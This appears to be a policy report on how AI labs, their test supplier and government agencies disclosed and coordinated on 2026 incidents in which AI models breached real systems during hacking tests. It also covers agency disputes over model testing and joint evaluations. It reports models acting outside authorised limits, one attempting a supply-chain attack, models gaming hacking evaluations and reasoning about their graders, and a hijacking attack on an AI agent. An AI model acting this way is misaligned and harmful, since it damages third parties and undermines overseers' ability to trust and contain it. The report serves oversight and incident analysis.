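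Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the mistake before late July, according to Anthropic. Both have an interest in saying so, but no published evidence contradicts it. The discovery began when OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and had found three breaches by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had done much the same thing, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a post on outside testing. OpenAI hadn't known about that breach.

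Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta later that week. Google confirmed its three breaches only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public took a single supplier's problem for a series of separate escapes. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's go back to January.

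It is unclear how far these incidents were a single problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to one test scenario, in which a made-up company's name matched a real web address, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The incidents all involved an unintended internet connection, about which the labs and their supplier had evidently misunderstood each other. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the two sides hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that normally use the internet.

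Nobody noticed the January breach at the time, so there was no warning to share. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it and told the other labs, those labs could have checked their connections before April and May. Even Anthropic's deliberate search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed the breach. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering further transcripts for an outside investigator, and then searched about 481 million transcripts to make sure there were no more breaches.

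Irregular had the best chance of noticing early because it ran tests for all four labs. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and each lab had 5,000 simulations on record, the chance that a given lab's records contained at least one breach would be 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. For Irregular, with all 20,000, it would be about 86%. Someone would still have had to spot the breach, usually hundreds of steps into a run, in logs full of attacks that the models were supposed to make. Irregular says existing monitoring tools do this badly because they also flag most of the legitimate activity.

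All four labs belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its agreement, but none has said it used the agreement to pass on this warning. The problem was in a supplier's test network, so it doesn't clearly count as a vulnerability in a model, a threat to a model or a dangerous capability. Irregular, which connected the four cases, isn't a member of the Forum.

Google's seven weeks of silence probably did little to endanger the other labs, since Irregular had already warned them and Anthropic had described the problem publicly. But it left everyone else with an incomplete picture. When The Record asked Irregular in early August whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson would say only that the investigation continued, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular then published an account, saying it had waited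 for public comments from "all relevant customers", though Google hadn't yet made any. Security experts criticised the account for leaving key questions open, and it didn't give the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Officials who were deciding that summer how seriously to take such breaches had an incomplete count unless Google or Irregular had told them privately. Google says it notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, but it hasn't said which ones or when.

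Government testers can also be slow to share information. On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that models from OpenAI and another lab had acted outside the limits of one of its tests. AISI contained the activity within about an hour but, according to OpenAI, did not tell the company until 3 August.

### What OpenAI told the Australian inquiry

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he apologised and said the response "was not good enough". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to attend.

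Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" and to make sure several parts of a government were told. He said staff wrote to a security inbox rather than a minister because they saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

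He also said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary notices and should have asked more people how to do it well. By mid-September OpenAI had set a standard for public disclosure, which allowed six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. If the longer period had applied to the Medicare breach and begun on 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the email.

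The scale of the problem explains some of the delay, but not why OpenAI sent nothing for four weeks. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 and spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. A team that finds dozens of possible break-ins at once has to decide which to check first, and a portal of non-sensitive statistics would be a low priority for most teams.

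Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations. Australia's government was considering whether to require such reporting and whether the breach had broken existing law.

### Why labs hold back, and when delay is defensible

When a lab tells an organisation about a break-in that had gone unnoticed, the organisation also learns that it may have a legal claim, and against whom. The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and whether police had contacted them about possible computer-misuse offences, but none of them answered. A lab's lawyers must also expect a notice to one agency to reach others. OpenAI's email to a security inbox led within weeks to a government task force and hostile questions in parliament.

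Competition discourages openness too. An honest account of a breach during testing can reveal what a lab has in development. Anthropic's reports, for example, disclosed an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, one of its most advanced models at the time. A lab that discloses alone also looks more careless than rivals that had the same problem and kept quiet. Google told The Guardian that it had seen no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Whether a model did damage is a reasonable test for how urgent a notice is, but using it to decide whether to disclose at all leaves the company responsible for the breach to judge the damage.

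Uncertainty is the most defensible reason to wait, and Anthropic's experience supports it. Six days after finding its first three breaches, Anthropic published an account that attributed them mainly to operational failures and said its models had believed they were in a simulation. After weeks of further work, it withdrew part of that account. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that one model's conduct was seriously misaligned. Anthropic blames its early overconfidence partly on its wish to disclose quickly, and the Forum sees the same risk in tight deadlines.

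But Anthropic's mistake was about why the models had acted as they did. The affected organisations needed to know that someone had been in their systems, and roughly where, and Anthropic knew this on the second day of its review. Services Australia, too, confirmed the Medicare flaw within four days of reading an email that did little more than describe what the model had reached. It could have done the same in August. The facts OpenAI wanted to establish first would have mattered for a public statement, but the agency didn't need them to begin its own checks and take the portal offline.

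The public can reasonably wait longer than the affected organisation. Announcing a flaw before it is repaired can lead attackers to it, and several agencies asked Anthropic not to name them in October for that reason. The Australian government also wanted time. A day after the minister's advisers were first briefed, the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay between the email and the Prime Minister's announcement, though a short delay was justified while technicians were still checking the logs. Such an agreement needs an end date, because the incident may embarrass both parties and neither has much reason to end the silence.

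Early notices will produce more false alarms. OpenAI now intends to send notices even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, so some recipients will spend days looking for damage that isn't there. A lab can limit this wasted work by keeping its first report short and asking little of the recipient. It should also find out who reads the inbox it sends reports to.

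## Coordinating agencies that compete

When a lab sends its report to the right agency, other agencies may still not learn of it. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach four days after the portal went offline. In Washington, several agencies wanted a role in evaluating AI models in 2026, and officials disagreed about who should make the final decision.

### How a concern should move

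Suppose the lab in the substation case passes the tester's report to CAISI. CAISI can repeat the bypass but needs the NSA's knowledge of attackers. CISA can find out which electricity companies use that type of controller, and an Energy Department laboratory can check whether the code would open a real circuit breaker.

One agency should lead. It keeps the file under the original reference number, asks each of the others a specific question, and goes back to the lab with a single set of requests. Without a lead, four agencies might ask the lab's engineers for the same logs, or each might assume that another has already asked. The lead doesn't have to decide every question in the file, so CAISI could run the case while the NSA still judges what attackers want.

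The lead also needs a named person in each agency, with a deputy, who has the clearance to read the file and the authority to get an answer. Otherwise a request can sit unread in a general inbox, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did.

The people named should be required to answer by a set date. Three weak signs can together make a flaw more likely than not, but only if all three agencies reply. "We looked and found nothing" is a useful reply. "We can't tell you" is also useful, because the lead can then ask for a tear line. The deadlines could match those for tear-line requests, which are a week for routine matters and a day for imminent threats.

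Competition between agencies makes it harder to share concerns about an AI system, even when everyone acts in good faith. If two agencies' mandates overlap, each can point to a document that appears to put it in charge, and a lab can choose the agency it expects to be easier to deal with. An agency's findings are also its best argument for next year's budget, so it has a reason to withhold an interesting finding until it can take credit for it. And if officials expect the lead agency to lose its director or its role soon, they will put off answering its questions.

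### The dispute over testing in 2026

Much of what the public knows about this dispute comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had taken sides. The table separates their accounts from published texts and public statements.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's new director is out within days | Widely reported; the reasons come from unnamed officials |
| May | White House officials have CAISI withdraw its announcement of new lab agreements | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
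| Early June | Executive order and national security memorandum | Published texts |
| June | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed people familiar with the matter; Congress later asked why the reports had stopped |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | His own statement |
| 12 October | Three senior CAISI officials are to move to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
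| November | CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
| 3 December | Government and companies set dates for a voluntary safety accord | White House statement |

The director who left in April was Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. He had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, but lasted four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. It is reasonable to worry about a tester evaluating his former employer, but the government could have kept Burns out of evaluations of Anthropic's models.

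His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the head of NIST was still acting director in November. Each time the director changes, labs and partner agencies have to start again with someone new. The centre also has a small budget, $10 million a year, which would pay for less than three weeks of OpenAI's search through its old agent runs.

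In May, CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. None of them is quoted as saying that the agreements had ended, and CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. But outsiders had been able to see from the announcement which labs CAISI worked with, and so where to take a concern about those labs.

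The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence, came out in the same week. These are the parts that matter most for sharing concerns:

| Task | In charge | Consulted or reviewing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws (order) | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 30 days |
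| Classified test of hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for labs (order) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce through NIST | 60 days |
| Deciding which models are "covered" (order) | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department | None |
| Partnerships to help labs protect their technology (memorandum) | Defense, Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | Science adviser | 120 days |
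| Standard methods for testing AI used in national security (memorandum) | Defense through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | Science adviser, National Cyber Director | 120 days |

Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions CAISI. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role in designing the test and the framework, but doesn't require the NSA director to consult it when deciding which models are covered. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on covered models, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA's knowledge of real attackers is a good reason to involve it.

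An earlier draft of the executive order would have had the agencies consult NIST's director directly. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) points out that the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary instead. This gives the Secretary a formal say, but it puts another office between CAISI's testers and the agencies designing the test. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days' early access to a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the figure at 30.

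These texts kept CAISI's role but left it undefined. The order's test covers only hacking, so CAISI keeps its work on biological and chemical risks, and it is still officially industry's main contact. But the memorandum tells other agencies to form partnerships with labs, which may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises (staged attacks to find weaknesses). The agencies must coordinate these contacts only "when practicable". A lab with a concern could therefore take it to CAISI, the NSA or the Energy Department, and could cite an official text to support any of those choices.

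The substation bypass would probably fall outside the order's clearinghouse, which deals with flaws in software, not weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The memorandum comes closer to covering it, because it defines "AI incident response" to include both malfunctions and attacks. But its public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign the task to anyone. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may assign it.

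The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. Some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others complained that the order had set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. On the record, the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "the entire administration is working closely together" and praised Cairncross. Her quoted remarks neither confirmed nor denied the halt, and they don't rule out a disagreement over who decides.

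A pause in publishing could be justified while the NSA was setting a secret threshold, since published scores might hint at where it lay. But the order's last deadline for the test passed on 1 August, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". Without the reports, the substation tester and others outside the classified process have lost a public source for comparing models.

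### The move towards the White House

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He works with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

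The Super Intelligence Force could still help with the problem of scattered reports. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and its work includes examining existing ways of reporting AI breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. If the period began with the announcement, its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027. However, Trump told the Force to keep America ahead in AI, so its members may be reluctant to press a concern that would delay a release.

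About a week later, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official cited the coordination problems with Commerce, while a senior Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, according to CNA. Each official's account favors their own side, so the two accounts don't establish why the move was planned.

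In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article doesn't name. Informal reporting makes decisions hard to trace. A lab that consulted NIST's website would send its concern to Commerce, but someone in the White House might decide what happened to it. If a finding went no further, there might be no record of who had stopped it.

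Most recently, on 3 December, the administration's task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these steps involves CAISI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had already asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is to compare models across labs, since an auditor hired by one lab may see only that lab's models. Such an auditor may also lack access to classified knowledge about attackers.

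### A supplier both banned and in use

Officials disagreed about who should test models and also about whether the government could trust Anthropic, one of the companies making them. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

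In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, and neither the agencies nor Anthropic responded at the time (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Meanwhile, the White House was discussing wider federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In May, CAISI announced its renegotiated agreement to test Anthropic's models.

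These positions may be compatible. Hegseth worried that a supplier might restrict or change software that soldiers depend on. If the same model refuses to help an NSA analyst look for a software flaw, the analyst may lose only an afternoon of work. The June memorandum allows for such differences. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or change a system without the government's approval. However, agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and threat intelligence. They must report each exception to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell other agencies that use the same supplier.

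Other agencies can learn very little from the label "supply-chain risk" alone. It could mean that a model leaks data, that a foreign power has tampered with it, or that its maker and the Pentagon disagree about a contract. To share a judgement of trustworthiness, officials would have to state the model, the intended use, the failure they fear and their evidence. They might record in one entry that Claude is unsuitable for autonomous weapons because its maker forbids that use, and in another that it found flaws reliably on an isolated network. CISA could then rely on the second entry without taking a side on the first.

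Seventeen former national security officials argued for a similar standard in a court filing on 20 October. They said agencies must identify a specific threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and document their reasoning before they act. Hegseth made his formal determination four days after the public announcement, a sequence the officials called "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The timing supports their criticism, though it doesn't show whether the underlying worry was mistaken.

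The Pentagon also did not let Anthropic respond before it acted. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which the company could have "readily dispelled", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after deployment. If officials had first raised the concern with the lab's engineers, they might have discovered the misunderstanding months earlier.

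The case may also make labs more cautious about raising concerns. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that, according to the appeals court opinion, a turning point came when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military mission. The Pentagon and its main contractor began to doubt whether the company would keep its software running. The worry was serious because lives could depend on the software, but other labs may conclude that asking how a customer uses a model can count against them.

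The courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two laws. One defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation under that law "illegal and baseless" and set it aside. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she also found the designation was "unlawful retaliation" against the company. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that Act, two to one.

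The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates and on past refusals that the company had since resolved. All leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could treat many ordinary safeguards as a supply-chain risk.

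The designation under the Act remains in force, and the Pentagon can still require contractors to keep Anthropic's products out of the work it covers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). The California ruling, which Asianet Newsable reported kept the ban lifted, concerned the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

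### One assessor or several

The government could try to end such disputes by giving one office the power to judge AI models. Two departments might argue for months over a question that an office close to the president can settle in a day. Such an office may also have an easier time getting money and staff with security clearances. The Associated Press reports that some people expect CAISI to gain prominence, and perhaps funding, from moving closer to Trump. Labs would benefit from dealing with only one set of testers.

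The same authority makes it easier to suppress an unwelcome finding. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the tech industry. None of the reporting shows that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders can hardly check while the centre publishes nothing. Its staff have also seen a director leave after four days. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, fears that treating model safety as a national security matter will draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

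CAISI would be open to outside influence if it stayed at Commerce, a department that promotes American business. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. The company may value the centre's skill, or it may prefer a tester it already knows.

To see what a second assessor adds, suppose that 5 of 100 models have serious flaws. An assessor misses 20% of serious flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound models.

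- One assessor catches 4 of the flawed models on average and raises about 10 false alarms.
- Two independent assessors both miss a flaw only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so between them they catch 4.8 on average. At least one of them is wrong about 19% of the sound models (1 − 0.9²), which makes about 18 false alarms.

Adding a second assessor nearly doubles the false alarms and catches less than one extra flawed model. That is a poor trade-off if either assessor can block a release, because 18 sound models would be held up. The trade-off is much better if an alarm from only one assessor leads to a few days of joint checking, especially when a missed flaw could black out a city.

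The benefit shrinks if both assessors tend to make the same mistakes. If the second misses half of the flaws that the first missed, 10% get past both instead of 4%. Shared test scripts or a shared boss could cause this. The memorandum's standard test methods will make results from different agencies easier to compare, but every agency that relies on them may miss the same flaws. A second examination of Dual_EC_DRBG was similarly worth little because NIST deferred to the NSA.

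The officials who complained about duplication were therefore partly right. The classified test and CAISI's evaluations both cover hacking, so a lab may have to do similar work twice. The repetition is worthwhile if CAISI reaches its result before seeing the NSA's and the two agencies then compare results. But the order doesn't specifically require the NSA to share its assessments with CAISI.

A sensible compromise would centralise the administration but keep the assessments separate. One lead body would keep the records, set the deadlines and deal with the lab. Each assessor would write down its conclusion and evidence before seeing the others', and the lead would have to pass on any dissent unedited. The joint group that responded to SolarWinds is a precedent for agencies working closely without merging. Separate assessments take longer than an order from one office, so in an emergency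 the lead could take an easily reversed step, such as suspending an agency's use of the model for a week, while the assessors finish.

Dissent would still be risky if the White House could quietly remove whoever wrote it. Congress could establish CAISI in law, give its director a fixed term, and require written reasons for dismissing the director early. A president might still find a way to remove a director, but doing so without explaining why would be harder.

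## Running a joint evaluation

CAISI can't settle the substation concern by itself. Its staff can run the tester's script on the public model, but only the lab can supply a version without filters, work out which filter failed and repair it. CAISI and the lab need a joint evaluation, a test in which a lab and one or more government bodies share access, methods or results. Secrecy, commercial caution or the lack of one specialist can spoil such a test at any stage, and readers of the result may be unable to tell.

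### The agreement

The parties need to agree beforehand which models the government may test and when, what its testers may see, whom they may tell, and who may publish the results. If they start negotiating only after someone raises a concern, the lab may launch the model before they reach an agreement.

CAISI has agreements with five large US labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't mention Meta, which also develops frontier models. The agreements cover research and testing, both before and after a model's release. The tests before release often use models with reduced safeguards. Testers can work in classified settings.

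Specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes more than ten agencies. According to NIST, its fields include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The substation bypass falls under at least two of them.

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. It didn't say how many serious flaws CAISI had found or how many of those the labs had fixed, so outsiders can't judge from the total how useful the evaluations were.

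Because the agreements are voluntary, a lab can leave a model out or delay access until a few days before launch. Outsiders would see only that the model came out with no government result, and couldn't tell whether nobody had tested it, testers had found nothing, or someone had blocked publication. Asked in Parliament in January 2026 whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, the British minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

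Governments can also agree to test models together. In April 2024, the US and British institutes agreed to run joint tests and to share findings and access, according to AISI. When NIST announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said the US institute also planned to work with its British partner on the safety feedback it gave the two labs. The institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. In July 2026, the two bodies published a joint test of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that they could test without its developer's permission.

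### What the lab hands over

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both from 12 September, show how much a lab can share with government testers. The table lists what each lab gave to testers trying to get past its safeguards.

| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI |
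|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototypes that weren't yet public | Several early versions of its filters |
| Models | Versions with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Documents | Internal rules on biological misuse | Filter design, known flaws, detailed content rules |
| Live information | Reasoning of the models that watch for misuse | The score its filters gave each attempt |
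| Special conditions | No account bans; some protections switched off during tests | None mentioned |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily at critical times |

Anthropic's testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Having several versions also helps testers explain why an attack fails. Suppose the substation script stops working on the public model. If the unprotected version still writes working attack code, a filter stopped the script, and a better script might get through. If the unprotected version can't write the code either, there was no working attack code for the filter to block. Testers who have only the public version can't distinguish between these cases.

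Labs have reasons to withhold the unprotected version of a model and the design of its filters. The unprotected version is dangerous if stolen, and the filter design is a trade secret. If a lab withholds the unprotected version, the report will probably record only that the model refused, not what it could do if the safeguards failed.

A lab may also keep training a model after the test. In 2025 UK AISI examined what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, so the version customers received may have been slightly different.

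Testers need transcripts and logs as well as the model, because a score shows how often a model succeeded but not how. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that gets the answer by a shortcut gets the same score as one that carries out the attack, so testers who see only the scores will overrate it. They could also underrate a model that failed because of a broken tool if nobody reads the log.

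The model's written reasoning helps testers but can't settle every question. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers the model's tests and risks, discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is grading or monitoring it. OpenAI currently measures metagaming only where the model puts it into words, so a tester who finds no such passage can't conclude that the model wasn't doing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

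Testers with this much access will find flaws that few attackers could. OpenAI points out that UK AISI had information that no outsider has, and that the system for banning suspicious accounts was turned off during its tests. The testers have to report that bans were off, or readers will overestimate the danger of a bypass that took hundreds of attempts to develop.

### Who tests, and under what conditions

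In July 2025 a CAISI team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The team at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. But its members knew both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security, and they got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. Testers who lack the right expertise usually report in good faith that they found no serious problem. A team with only one of these two kinds of expertise might have recorded both flaws as harmless.

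In the substation case, clearance rules or export law may keep the best engineer or analyst off the team. If that happens, the report should state which questions nobody on the team could answer.

Anthropic gave its testers lists of known flaws so that they could choose promising targets. This saves time, but it may lead testers towards weaknesses that the lab already understands. One or two testers could start without the lists.

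It makes sense to begin with unclassified tests, because the lab's engineers can watch and everyone can discuss the results. In these tests, CAISI and the lab could establish that the bypass works on the public model and that the code opens a circuit breaker on a test bench. A smaller classified test could then assess whether the code gives a known hostile group anything it lacks. From the classified test, the lab may get only a "yes" or a score, without an explanation its engineers could use. If the agencies run everything in a classified setting, the lab may not receive even the findings that didn't need to be classified.

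The results also depend on how much computing testers let an agent use, as AISI found when it raised its limits. In its hardest hacking test, published on 1 December 2026, agents had to take over a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded in every completed run. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

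Running a powerful agent without safeguards is also dangerous, as UK AISI learned in July 2026. AISI says it was comparing two simulated networks by testing seven models over 122 runs. It gave the agents a live internet connection so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. It thinks this omission may have contributed to what followed. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install, as the attackers did with Orion.

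UK AISI described changes to its security on 1 October and said that work remained. An agreement for this kind of test should name the person who watches the agents and can stop them. It should also set a time limit for telling the lab, to avoid a repeat of UK AISI's six-day delay.

### Returning the findings, repair and retest

The 2025 accounts give some figures for what happened after testers found a flaw.

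| Test | Finding | Repair | Time to repair | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws; the combined attack worked about 50% of the time | OpenAI fixed the flaws | Within one business day | None published |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to filters | Not given for each report; testing ran from May to August 2025 | UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger |
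| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's filters | Several kinds of bypass, some of them universal | Patches and better detection; one finding led to a redesign | Not given | Testers kept getting newer versions; no success rates published |

The attack on ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, with a working demonstration. The demonstration probably helped OpenAI fix the vulnerability so quickly, because its engineers didn't have to spend days trying to reproduce the attack from a vague description. If classification rules had kept the demonstration from OpenAI, the company might have set the report aside because it couldn't reproduce the attack.

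The quickest fix isn't always the best, because it may leave the underlying weakness in place. When government testers showed Anthropic a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, the company restructured its safeguards to address the weakness behind a whole class of attacks, rather than blocking only that disguise. If the substation lab blocks only stories about repairs, an attacker can try a story about staff training. The sign of a shallow fix is a series of reports over the following months describing attacks that look different but exploit the same weakness.

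Only a retest can show whether a repair worked, and the number of attempts it needs depends on how often the attack succeeded before. If the attack succeeds with probability p and the repair did nothing, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To bring this below 5%, testers need at least this many attempts, rounded up:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an attack that works half the time, like the one on ChatGPT Agent, five attempts are enough. The substation script worked in 6% of attempts, so its retest needs 49. Ten failures in a row after the repair would show very little, because the script would fail ten times in a row against an unrepaired model about 54% of the time. Even 49 failures would be evidence only about that script, so the testers should also try variations.

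UK AISI's work with OpenAI came closest to a proper cycle. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. This is OpenAI's account, but AISI welcomed its publication, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the tests had led to concrete security improvements at both labs. Neither lab published a success rate measured after a repair. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a CAISI retest of ChatGPT Agent, though CAISI may have done one.

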